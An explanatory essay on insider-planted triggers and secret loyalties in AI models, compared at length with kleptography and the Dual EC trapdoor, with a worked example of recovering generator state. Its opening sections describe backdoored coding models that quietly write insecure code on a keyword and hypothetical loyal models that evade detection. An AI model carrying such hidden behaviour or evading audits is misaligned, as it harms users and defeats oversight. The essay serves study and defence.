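# Insider-planted triggers in frontier AI models and the lessons of the Dual EC backdoor

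## What is a planted trigger, and why look to a cryptography scandal?

A planted trigger is an input, or a kind of situation, that switches on behaviour somebody has deliberately hidden in an AI model. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and anyone who knows of it can use it. Suppose a software company tries out a coding assistant before buying it. The assistant fixes bugs, writes sound code and passes all the company's tests. Security reviewers check a few hundred samples and find the usual number of mistakes. But when the assistant works on files that contain the name of one project, say "Bluebird", it writes slightly less secure code. It might miss a case in a login check or store a password with poor protection. Nobody at the company has a reason to type "Bluebird" during testing, so the tests don't reveal the backdoor, and ten times as many tests of the same sort wouldn't either.

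*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models, describes a much larger hypothetical case, set in 2028. A coding agent puts exploitable bugs only into code that looks American, and does so rarely enough that they seem like ordinary carelessness. Researchers at the developer take nine months to notice, and by then nobody can tell the sound code from the bad. In this scenario, a foreign intelligence service plants the trigger from outside. An insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to a model's development, from an engineer to a chief executive, would start with a considerable advantage.

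The 2028 scenario is fiction, but something resembling it has turned up in a released model. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes coding tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. With a neutral prompt, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times under each wording, so roughly 68 of 250 answers were flawed instead of the expected 48, a difference nobody could detect from a single answer.

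CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code, and suspects the behavior is a side effect of training it to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. So this is probably not a backdoor, since a backdoor is put there on purpose, but the measurements would look the same either way. Politically sensitive words were also an obvious thing for the researchers to try, which made this trigger easier to find than a word like "bluebird" would be.

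### Why nobody can read a model like a program

Such behaviour can hide because of the way developers make models. A language model is a neural network: layers of simple processing units, or neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, and that strength is a number, the weight. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds them up, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. Leaving out a constant term, that is

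$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n),$$

where the $x$'s are the incoming numbers and the $w$'s are the weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. A finished model is mostly a huge file of these numbers, together with a rather short program that does the multiplying.

Developers set a model's weights by training it, not by entering them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 experts, describes how this works. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them from across the internet, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make it do better. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In post-training,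 developers prepare the model for its intended use by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labour.

Pre-training data comes largely from the open web, so an outsider can try to tamper with a model by leaving material there and hoping that a developer picks it up. Most post-training data is private, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that altering it generally takes inside access. They also suspect that developers vet this private data less strictly because developers are thinking about poisoned web pages.

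In ordinary software, a programmer who wanted the Bluebird effect would have to write an instruction such as "if the project has this name, skip that check". A reviewer might overlook the instruction, but one who found it could say what it does. A model contains no such instruction. Whatever connects "Bluebird" to weaker code is spread over a great many weights, none of which means much by itself. Dario Amodei, in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, repeats a saying of Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' inner workings, that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

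Researchers can now interpret parts of a model, but nobody can yet go through a whole one and confirm that they have found everything in it. Most single neurons respond to many unrelated concepts. There are methods for separating these into cleaner pieces, and Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million such pieces in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more. Single weights are harder to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used an automated pipeline to write a short description of when a given weight matters, and counted the weight as interpretable only if the description held up on new text. This worked for 12 to 31% of the weights in "sparse" models, which have far fewer working connections than usual, and for a smaller share in ordinary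 dense models.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm is secure under certain conditions. The widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and defences tend to be chosen because they seem to work in practice.

Data poisoning, a term from the same catalogue, means altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. In NIST's standard example, an attacker poisons an image classifier so that it gives a chosen label whenever a small square of white pixels appears in the picture. A trigger like this has to be rare in normal use, or it would spoil the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious. A person with enough access could instead tamper with the training code or replace the finished weights.

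Black-box testing examines only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box testing also examines its code or weights. A black-box examiner of the Bluebird assistant would have to guess the name. Even if the examiner knew that the trigger was a pair of ordinary words from a list of 20,000, there would be 400 million ordered pairs to try, and an effect as faint as the one in DeepSeek-R1 would take hundreds of runs per pair to detect. Banerjee and Aarne therefore think black-box evaluation is unlikely to find backdoors. They have more hope for white-box methods, which don't require guessing the trigger but do rely on the patchy reading skills just described.

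### From sabotage to secret loyalty

A triggered backdoor is one of several things that a person could do to a model, and Banerjee and Aarne arrange the possibilities roughly by how hard they are to carry out. The crudest is sabotage, which simply makes the model worse: less intelligent, less reliable, or slower to run. Routine benchmarks would normally catch it. Systematic bias takes more work. A model that leans towards the Chinese Communist Party in everything it writes could do real damage if a whole government relied on it, but the lean shows up everywhere, so evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive topics over and over. (Agreeing on what a neutral answer would be is another matter, as Banerjee and Aarne concede.)

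Triggered backdoors are more worrying because they can lie dormant through every evaluation, and Banerjee and Aarne think they are already technically feasible. Besides insecure code, their examples include a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking and then fails to engage.

The far end of their range is the secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition deliberately put into a model to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests. Banerjee and Aarne have in mind a model that needs no trigger and would look for openings across all sorts of situations, adapting its behaviour to avoid detection. In early 2026, they judged that models lacked the awareness and agency for this but might soon acquire them. They also argue that the same tampering could produce a backdoor or a loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. Poisoned data that gives a weak model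 a crude bias might give a strong one a goal. This is reasoning, not an experimental result, and they are unsure whether poisoning the open web is precise enough to instil a loyalty at all. An insider working on post-training would have finer control.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, instead defines a secret loyalty by its beneficiary, the "principal", who might be a state, an AI company executive or some other powerful actor. Whether the model needs a trigger is a matter of degree. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same group, describes two scales. One runs from a loyalty that is activated only by a specific password to one that is active in every conversation. The other runs from a single fixed action to whatever actions the model selects as best for the principal.

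The Bluebird assistant is at the narrow end of both scales. If it weakens Bluebird's code to benefit a rival firm, it has both a backdoor and a secret loyalty. Classifying by loyalty is probably more useful to an auditor, because the list of people who might want a model's loyalty is much shorter than the list of possible triggers.

### Random numbers and the bodies that vouch for them

Cryptographers have faced a version of this problem for longer. Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a number that only the intended parties should have. The scrambling method is usually public, so secrecy depends on nobody else guessing the key. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, which is far too many to try. But the key's length only protects the message if the computer picked the key unpredictably.

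Computers are not good at being unpredictable. As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain, a machine collects a small amount of physical randomness from its hardware, cleans out any bias, and then stretches what is left into as many numbers as it needs. The stretching is the job of a pseudorandom number generator. This is a deterministic algorithm with an internal state $s$, from which it computes at each step an output $r$ and the next state:

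$$r_i = g(s_i), \qquad s_{i+1} = f(s_i).$$

The rules $f$ and $g$ are public, and only the state is secret. Anyone who learns the state at some moment can compute every later number, so a secure generator must make it infeasible to work out the state from the outputs.

Attackers can see some of the generator's outputs, because a secure connection sends some random numbers unencrypted as "nonces" (numbers for one-time use). The connection may then draw a secret key from the same generator. If an eavesdropper can recover the generator's state from the nonce, they can compute the key and read the traffic, however long the key is and even if the encryption itself is flawless. Statistical tests may not detect the weakness. They can catch biased output, but a sequence may look perfectly random to everyone except the holder of a trapdoor, which is secret knowledge about the design that defeats its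 security.

Few programmers can judge a generator for themselves. Bernstein and colleagues note that they could read the whole literature and choose well, but that takes a long time, and home-made generators usually turn out to be unsafe once outsiders examine them. So most developers follow standards. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Department of Commerce and publishes its standards online for free. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is a non-profit organisation that sells its standards. It is also the American member of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which comprises the national institutes of more than 160 countries. Laboratories also validate products, which means testing whether they conform to a NIST standard, but not whether the standard itself is good.

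The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence agency. It intercepts and decrypts foreign communications and also helps to protect American ones. It has a legitimate role in setting standards because of its protective work, but its codebreaking gives it a motive to abuse that role.

In the mid-2000s, NIST, ANSI and ISO all adopted Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random number generator supplied by the NSA. Its design allowed for a trapdoor. Some participants in the standards work knew this by 2005, and two Microsoft researchers said so publicly in 2007. NIST still kept Dual EC in the standard, and dozens of commercial software libraries offered it. NIST withdrew it only after the press reported on leaked NSA documents in 2013.

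The episode is worth comparing with AI because users are in a similar position. People who ran software with Dual EC in it could not find out how the designers had chosen two of its constants, and had to trust a maker who knew. People who use an AI model have to trust the developer, and everyone with access inside it, about what went into the training. Ordinary tests do not remove the need for trust in either case, because they check whether the product does its job, and a product with a backdoor can do its job perfectly well for everyone who is not a target.

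## What is kleptography?

Kleptography is the study of cryptographic systems built to leak secrets to their maker while looking normal. Adam Young and Moti Yung founded the field in 1996, when they asked what a manufacturer could do to customers who use its encryption devices but can't look inside them. Their work drew on an older method of hiding a message in plain view and an older demonstration that a program's source code may not reveal what the program does.

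Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, arrived at the first idea through arms control. Under a test-ban treaty, one country might keep monitoring equipment on another's territory. The owner adds some agreed digits to each reading and encrypts the whole, so that a forgery would stand out. The host country gets a decryption key so that it can check that only readings go out. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how the owner can cheat. If every message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same reading, the host decrypts whichever one arrives, finds what it expected and lets it pass. The owner can tell the two forms apart, and so learns one extra bit from the equipment's choice between them. Simmons called this a subliminal channel, because it sits in the open and yet detecting it can be as hard as breaking the encryption.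 Each hidden bit uses up one of the bits that guard against forgery. With 16 guard bits, a random forgery passes once in 65,536 attempts, and with one of them diverted it passes once in 32,768. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, can carry more hidden data. In the two schemes Simmons examined, a third of each signed message was unused and could carry a hidden message as long as the open one.

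The second idea comes from Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions that a machine can run. Compilers are programs too, and the one for the language C was itself in C, so each new version had to pass through the previous one. Thompson altered a compiler so that, when it translated the login program of the Unix operating system, the result would also accept a password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and put both alterations back. After that the source could be cleaned up completely, and every later compiler would still carry the backdoor. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code gives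 protection against this, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. (A later PhD dissertation describes a countermeasure, but it needs a second compiler that the same attacker hasn't reached.)

In Simmons's channel, the sender and the receiver both know that the channel exists. Young and Yung extended the idea to a manufacturer that hides the sender inside someone else's device without the user's knowledge.

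### The SETUP

In the mid-1990s the US government was offering encryption hardware called Capstone that would let the authorities recover users' keys. The hardware was tamper-resistant, so users would have had to take its inner workings on trust. Young and Yung described a trapdoor that a dishonest maker could hide in such hardware, which they called a SETUP (Secretly Embedded Trapdoor with Universal Protection). They showed that SETUPs were possible in several standard systems, and implemented one for generating keys in RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Its speed compared well with that of PGP, a popular encryption program of the time, so slowness would not have given it away.

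In the lecture slides *Kleptography*, Yung compares an honest system $C$ with an altered version $C'$. The altered version must run efficiently, and no efficient test that sees only inputs and outputs can distinguish it from $C$, unless the attacker runs the test. This rules out crude methods, such as secretly switching to a weak algorithm, because a tester who checked for them could detect them from the outputs.

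The leak must also be usable only by the attacker. Given enough public outputs of $C'$, the attacker can almost certainly recover at least one of the user's secrets, but for everyone else $C'$ is as hard to break as $C$. A maker who simply weakened the product would also help criminals and rival governments. An agency that wants to read foreign traffic therefore has good reason to prefer an exclusive leak when its own country uses the same equipment.

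The last requirement is that reverse engineering the device doesn't let anyone else use the backdoor. Somebody who opens the device and works out what it does may well discover that it is running the wrong algorithm, and can then expose the maker. But they still can't recover the secrets the attacker has already stolen, and ideally they can't recover future ones either.

This sounds impossible if one thinks of ordinary encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks. A device that encrypted its leak in this way would have to contain the key, and whoever opened the device would then have it too. Yung notes that a random number generator with a fixed secret starting value fails for the same reason. Public-key encryption removes the difficulty because it uses two keys. If $E$ is encryption with the public key and $D$ is decryption with the private one, then for any secret $s$

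$$D(E(s)) = s,$$

and knowing how to compute $E$ gives no practical help in computing $D$. The device carries only $E$, which is like a padlock that anyone can snap shut. The attacker keeps $D$, the key to the padlock, somewhere else. The user's secret can then leave the device in locked form, disguised as part of its normal output, and a reverse engineer finds a padlock and no key.

In this sense, a SETUP combines two secure systems. The first protects the user from everyone except the attacker, and the second protects the attacker's channel from everyone else, including the user. Yung jokes that this is almost "provable insecurity", since both systems have security proofs that rest on the usual cryptographic assumptions about which problems are hard.

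Young and Yung named the field in a 1997 follow-up, which also sorted SETUPs into three strengths. Outsiders can't detect a weak SETUP, but the device's owner, who knows the private key it produced, can. Even the owner can't detect a regular SETUP from the device's outputs. With a strong SETUP, the owner can take the device apart between uses, study it fully and keep using it, and still not be able to recover other people's keys or tell which outputs carry a leak.

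The same paper measured how much a SETUP leaks as $m$ secrets out of every $n$. Its main example was the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. Yung describes a version that gives the attacker $t$ out of every $t+1$ such keys, and presents the alleged backdoor in Dual EC as an instance of the same logic. Diffie–Hellman has no large pool of spare bits like the one Simmons found in signatures, so removing the spare bits from a protocol doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of leak.

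Some early critics told Young and Yung that kleptography was just theory, since real attackers had plenty of easier methods. That was a fair point about most attackers, but it became less convincing after the press reported on the leaked NSA documents in 2013.

### Which algorithms can an attacker subvert?

In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Yeh (2025) divides it into the older kleptography and the study of "algorithm-substitution attacks", which developed after the leaks. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) began the newer branch with *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*. They consider symmetric encryption, where sender and receiver share one key, and suppose that an agency has replaced the encryption code in, say, a closed-source web browser with a version that contains an extra key belonging to the agency.

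They define success through two guessing games. In both, a referee flips a coin and runs either the honest code or the subverted code, and a player looks at the resulting ciphertexts (encrypted messages) and guesses which it was. The player's score is

$$\text{advantage} = 2 \Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1,$$

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for always being right. In the detection game the players are the users, who know their own keys but not the agency's. In the surveillance game the player is the agency, which knows its own key but not the users'. The agency's ideal is an advantage close to 1 for itself and close to 0 for the users.

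Bellare and colleagues proved that it can have both against a very large class of schemes. Their general result covers encryption that is randomised and keeps no memory from one message to the next, subject to a mild technical condition that common schemes meet. The agency recovers a user's whole key after about as many messages as the key has bits, whatever the messages are about. If the scheme uses $r$ random bits per message and the users examine $q$ ciphertexts, then

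$$\text{users' advantage} \le \frac{q}{2^{2^r}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of breaking a standard cryptographic component and should be tiny. Seven random bits are plenty. For $r = 7$ and a billion ciphertexts, the first term is about $3 \times 10^{-30}$. Real schemes typically use 96 to 128 bits.

The bound holds even for users who know their own keys and have worked out the best possible test. It applies only to tests of inputs and outputs, so someone who reads the code may still find the substitution. Bellare and colleagues were cautious about relying on this. Few experts review the big open-source cryptographic libraries, and a compiler like Thompson's could insert the substitution even after an honest review of the source code.

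An encryption scheme has unique ciphertexts if, for a given key, message and memory state, the receiver's program will decrypt only one ciphertext to that message. A subverted encryption program must then produce that ciphertext, or the message will not decrypt correctly. Bellare and colleagues proved that, for such schemes, the agency's advantage is exactly zero as long as every message decrypts correctly.

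Even if the honest program is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and state, the receiver might accept other ciphertexts, and a subverted program could then choose among them. Randomness in encryption also can't simply be removed, because it stops an eavesdropper from noticing that somebody has sent the same message twice. If sender and receiver both count the messages instead, the same text encrypts differently each time without giving the program a choice of ciphertexts. Bellare and colleagues also showed how to convert several existing schemes to this form without making them inefficient.

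The guarantee depends on the users' keys having come from an honest source. It doesn't cover timing leaks, in which a program could pass information through the pattern of slight delays between messages. It also applies only to the encryption step, while a full protocol sends other random values.

The shakiest assumption is that every message decrypts correctly. A program could be meant to return its input unchanged but return zero at one secret 128-bit value. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in $10^{20}$ of hitting that value, while an attacker who knows it can use it at will. Russell, Tang and colleagues, in *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, call this an input trigger, and the "Bluebird" assistant works in much the same way. If even a single failure this rare is tolerated, no symmetric encryption scheme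 resists subversion, even with unique ciphertexts. A tester who watches the messages in actual use may still notice the failure when it happens.

### Defences and what they take on trust

Bellare and colleagues had assumed that keys were generated honestly. In *Cliptography*, Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015), including Yung, made the harsher assumption that the attacker supplies every algorithm, including the one that generates keys. "Cliptography" is their name for clipping the power of kleptography. Their defender is a tester, called the watchdog, who has the correct specification and compares the supplied programs with it.

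An offline watchdog tests the programs once, before use, as black boxes. An online watchdog also sees the messages exchanged during use, and an omniscient one sees the users' secrets too. A scheme is subversion-resistant if there is an efficient watchdog that, against every efficient attacker, either has a real chance of catching the subversion or leaves the attacker with practically no gain. The offline version is the most attractive because the tester has the least to do.

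An offline watchdog is useful against deterministic programs when it knows what sort of inputs they will receive. If a program gives wrong answers on a fraction $\delta$ of those inputs, each random test catches it with probability $\delta$, and $n$ tests catch it with probability $1-(1-\delta)^n$. If the program is wrong 1% of the time, 500 tests have a better than 99% chance of catching it, but random testing still misses rare triggers.

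The watchdog can do much less with a program that is supposed to produce random values. It can run the program many times and look for repeated values. If there are few repeats, the maker can't reliably predict the next value, but the watchdog still can't rule out a hidden pattern. Whatever the watchdog tests, users have to trust that the specification is sound and that the program won't change its behaviour after the test. Russell and colleagues mostly ensure the second condition by assuming that programs keep no memory. In his slides, Yung warns about real systems where an attack starts only after a long period of normal service, or occurs once in a thousand uses.

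Hashing can protect against values that an attacker might have chosen. A hash function scrambles its input into a fixed-length output that nobody can control except by trial and error. Suppose a system needs a public parameter $i$, and the attacker holds a trapdoor for a few special values of it. If the system uses $h(i)$ in place of $i$, even a specially chosen $i$ will almost certainly produce a value for which the attacker has no trapdoor. Russell and colleagues proved that this works for one-way permutations, a basic building block that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and used the result to construct a random number generator without a backdoor. They describe their method as a formal version of designers' old habit of taking constants from sources like the digits of $\pi$ to show that they didn't choose them for a hidden purpose. The proof treats the specified hash function as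 perfectly random, which no real hash function is. The attacker may supply the code for it, but a watchdog has to check that code.

An attacker who writes the program that generates the random values can still use trial and error, by having the program compute each hash and reject results that don't suit the attacker. Russell and colleagues showed in their later paper that hashing alone therefore leaves a subliminal channel of at least one bit. One bit is enough to break public-key encryption by the usual standard, under which an eavesdropper shouldn't be able to tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no".

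Their answer is to split the program. One part generates random bits and another, deterministic part turns them into keys or ciphertexts, so that the watchdog can test the second part properly. They then split the generator again, into two parts that run in isolation and produce values $r_0$ and $r_1$. The user's computer joins the two and hashes them:

$$r = h(r_0 \,\|\, r_1).$$

Neither part has the other's value, so neither can compute $r$ in advance and steer it, even if one attacker wrote both parts with the same backdoor. Russell and colleagues proved that the attacker learns no more from the combined output than from honest randomness, and went on to protect any public-key encryption scheme that meets the usual standard.

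This defence works only if the two parts cannot communicate and the user's own machine puts the pieces together correctly. For messages longer than a bit or so, the machine must also perform one addition that the attacker can't tamper with, which avoids the problem of input triggers. The defence again assumes an idealised hash function and an offline watchdog. Russell and colleagues argue that other defences require more. The main rival, the "reverse firewall", is a trusted component that sits between the user and the network and mixes fresh randomness into every message. It needs its own trustworthy source of random numbers and works only with encryption schemes that allow such remixing. Isolation may be the most practical of these assumptions, since ordinary computers can already run programs separately from one another.

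### Room to hide a choice

All these results depend on choices that nobody can check. A standard may require a program to pick a value at random, but as Bellare and colleagues point out, you can never tell from the program's outward behaviour whether it did. They call this "the danger of choice", and they include in it the optional features and variable lengths that committees add to protocols to keep vendors happy.

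Better statistical tests won't remove the danger. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that secure hidden messaging is possible if any one-way function exists. Modern cryptography depends on such functions, so if ordinary encryption works, hidden channels should work too.

A maker who picks supposedly random values unobserved can hide a deliberate choice in them. The values can even be public, as in Dual EC, where the suspicious ones were constants printed in the standard. Training a neural network also uses random numbers, and researchers have asked what a dishonest trainer could conceal in them.

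## How did the trapdoor in Dual EC work?

The two suspicious constants in Dual EC are points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$, and the trapdoor is a single number that relates them. Anyone who knows this number and sees about 32 bytes of output can predict what the generator will produce until the machine mixes in fresh randomness.

For this purpose, an elliptic curve is the set of pairs of whole numbers $(x, y)$ that satisfy

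$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b \pmod p,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $p$ is a large prime, and "mod $p$" means that only the remainder after division by $p$ counts. There is a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third, and adding $Q$ to itself $s$ times gives a point written $sQ$. A computer can find $sQ$ in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling, even if $s$ is 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to go back from $Q$ and $sQ$ to $s$. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and a good deal of ordinary cryptography relies on its difficulty.

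In its most common version, Dual EC has a 256-bit state $s$. Writing $x(\cdot)$ for the $x$-coordinate of a point, each step is

$$\text{output} = x(sQ) \text{ without its top 16 bits}, \qquad \text{next state} = x(sP).$$

An eavesdropper who sees the output knows most of $x(sQ)$. That ought to be harmless, because it doesn't reveal $s$, and without $s$ there should be no way to get from $sQ$ to $sP$. But suppose that the eavesdropper knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. Then

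$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,$$

and the $x$-coordinate of $sP$ is the next state. The attacker never finds out $s$ and doesn't need to. From the next state onwards, they can run the public algorithm exactly as the victim's machine does.

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, made this public in August 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, a set of about nine slides for a session of short talks. The problem is how somebody chose $P$ and $Q$, not the curve itself, as Green explains in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). $P$ was the curve's usual base point, so only $Q$ was free to choose. *The basic back door*, a web page on the attack, shows that a designer could easily have exploited this by picking a secret number $e$, publishing $Q = eP$, and calculating $d$ from $e$ with standard arithmetic.

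### A version small enough to do by hand

The same trick works with powers of ordinary numbers, using remainders after division by 23 instead of the curve and $Q^s$ instead of $sQ$. Let $Q = 5$ and the secret $d = 3$. Then $5^3 = 125$, which leaves a remainder of 10, so the published constants are $P = 10$ and $Q = 5$.

Say the victim's generator is in state 7. It computes

$$\text{output} = 5^7 \equiv 17, \qquad \text{next state} = 10^7 \equiv 14 \pmod{23}.$$

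The attacker sees only the 17 and cubes it. The result, $17^3 = 4913 \equiv 14$, is the generator's next state, so the attacker can predict that the next output will be $5^{14} \equiv 13$ and the one after that will be 18. Cubing works because $(5^7)^3 = (5^3)^7 \equiv 10^7$.

The attacker can't run the generator backwards, though. They know the 14 but not the 7 that came before it, and on a real curve they would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find the 7.

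With numbers this small, anyone can find $d$ by trying 5, then $5^2$, then $5^3$. The real curve has about $2^{256}$ points. According to the NIST standard, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2007), the best attacks known at the time take around $2^{128}$ steps, as much work as guessing a 128-bit key. So only its maker could use a trapdoor in Dual EC, as Young and Yung required of a SETUP.

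### The sixteen missing bits

Because Dual EC drops the top 16 bits of each $x$-coordinate, the attacker has to try up to $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible values for them. The attacker can discard about half immediately because no point on the curve has the resulting $x$-coordinate. For each of the remaining roughly 33,000, the attacker multiplies the corresponding point by $d$, runs the generator forward one step and compares the result with the next few bytes of real output.

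Shumow and Ferguson did not have the $d$ for the official $Q$, so they tested this with a $Q$ they had made themselves. They report that 32 bytes of output (one full 30-byte block and two bytes of the next) were enough to identify the state in every experiment. They were probably a little lucky or ran only a few experiments. A wrong candidate passes a two-byte check once in 65,536 times, so with some 33,000 wrong candidates there should be a false match in roughly four runs out of ten, which a few more bytes of output would rule out.

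Dual EC has to drop some bits of each $x$-coordinate because only about half of all 256-bit numbers are $x$-coordinates of points on the curve. If it output whole $x$-coordinates, anyone could distinguish them from random numbers by checking whether they all belonged to that half. Dropping 16 bits reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Each 240-bit output has 65,536 possible 256-bit completions, and on average half of them are valid, meaning they are $x$-coordinates of points on the curve. Outputs with slightly more valid completions turn up slightly more often, so a tester can count a block's valid completions and, if the count is above average, guess that the block came from Dual EC.

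The bet is only just better than a coin toss. Brown and Gjøsteen (2007), in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator*, estimated the tester's advantage when the generator drops $k$ bits as

$$\text{advantage} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi \cdot 2^k}},$$

which for $k = 16$ is about 1 in 641. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006), in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, had got to the same place by experiment. After generating 1.32 million blocks, they calculated that a guess based on one block would be right about 50.08% of the time, which is the same advantage in different units. With 4,000 blocks the figure rose to 54.9%.

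Brown and Gjøsteen thought the bias was harmless for keys and nonces, but not for a stream cipher, which hides a message by combining it directly with the generator's output. The bias alone doesn't let anybody read ordinary traffic.

But the bias and the trapdoor both depend on each block having a short list of possible completions, which the tester counts and the holder of $d$ tries one by one. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko observed that keeping 176 bits of each block instead of 240 would make their test impractical. The list would then have $2^{80}$ entries, about $10^{24}$, and by Brown and Gjøsteen's formula the tester's advantage would fall below one in a trillion. An attacker with $d$ would have to try the same $10^{24}$ entries to recover one state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that this change would therefore also have closed the trapdoor, which nobody had publicly described when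 Schoenmakers and Sidorenko wrote. Shumow and Ferguson later suggested dropping about half the bits.

Barker and Kelsey considered dropping more than 16 or 17 bits and gave two reasons against it. It would further slow a generator that was already very slow, and the known theorems on how evenly $x$-coordinates are spread give weaker guarantees when fewer bits remain. The second reason is not a good one, because if 240 bits are close to uniform, any 176 of them are at least as close, whatever the theorems can show directly. The standard recommended keeping the maximum number of bits but allowed implementers to keep fewer, so a cautious programmer could have closed the trapdoor while still following the standard.

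### The extra step of March 2007

NIST published Dual EC in June 2006 and revised it nine months later. The revision matters because of a feature called additional input. A program that asks for random numbers may also supply some data of its own, such as the time, and the generator mixes a hash of this data, $h$, into its state. In the 2006 version, if $s$ was the state behind the last output, the next state was

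$$x\big((s \oplus h)P\big),$$

where $\oplus$ means flipping the bits of $s$ wherever $h$ has a 1.

This happened to spoil the trapdoor. The attacker can still get $sP$ from the output, but now needs $(s \oplus h)P$. If the generator had simply added $h$, an attacker who could guess the input could have computed the next state, because $(s + h)P = sP + hP$. No similar rule gives $(s \oplus h)P$ from $sP$ and $h$. In the small example, if the state is 7 and $h = 2$, flipping bits gives 5, so the next state is $10^5 \equiv 19$. The attacker has $10^7 \equiv 14$ and can compute $10^{7+2} = 10^9 \equiv 20$, but can't get 19 without first recovering the 7.

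The protection worked only for programs that supplied additional input with every request, and only if the attacker saw no more than 30 bytes from any one request. In a longer request, the generator made the second block without mixing in additional input, so the trapdoor worked as before.

The 2007 version adds a step at the end of every request that replaces $s$ with $x(sP)$, the number the trapdoor provides, before the next request mixes in its additional input. In the small example, the state goes from 7 to 14. The attacker cubes the output to get 14, flips the same bit to reach 12, and continues from there. The attacker still has to guess the additional input, but that isn't hard when it is a clock reading.

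In their list of revisions, Barker and Kelsey say the step provides "backtracking resistance", meaning that someone who steals the generator's current state should not be able to work out earlier outputs. The 2006 version did have a small gap. After each request, the generator still held the state that had produced the last block, so a thief could recompute that block but none before it.

Critics doubt that the gap called for this repair. *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, a web page on research by Bernstein, Lange and two colleagues, describes a simpler one, which produces the output first, then mixes in the input and updates the state. This gives full backtracking resistance with two curve multiplications per block instead of three, and it leaves the trapdoor broken. The page offers a theory that the NSA's original design had no additional input, that NIST added it without knowing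 about the trapdoor, and that the NSA then noticed the damage and persuaded NIST to revise the standard, but it also describes the intent as unclear. The theory fits, but it is also possible that the committee was just fixing a small flaw and did it clumsily.

### Choosing Q in the open

A designer can easily rule out a trapdoor of this kind by choosing $Q$ verifiably at random. The designer publishes an arbitrary string of bits, called a seed, puts it through a public hash function and converts the result into a point on the curve. If the result doesn't correspond to a point, the designer tries another seed. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it gives $Q$.

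As with Russell and colleagues' hashed parameters, the seed doesn't have to be random. Trying many seeds wouldn't help a dishonest designer, because finding how any of the resulting points relates to $P$ would still require solving the discrete logarithm problem.

Brown and Gjøsteen had already recommended a verifiably random $Q$ in a paper posted in February 2007. They proved that if two mathematical problems are hard, the points Dual EC computes, before it drops any bits, look random to any efficient test. The proof assumes that $Q$ is random, so it didn't apply to a $Q$ of unknown origin. They also noted that an adversary who knew $d$ could recover the generator's state immediately.

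The standard even contained a full procedure for making verifiably random points, with a separate seed for each point and a self-test that recomputed both whenever the generator started up. It gave no seed for its own $Q$. Users could generate replacements, although the standard advised them to keep the printed points and NIST's rules for certified products required it. Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, slides from December 2013, reports that as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever made their own. (A vendor who picked a new $Q$ privately, without a seed, would have shut out the NSA but could have held a trapdoor itself.)

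### What is proved and what people infer

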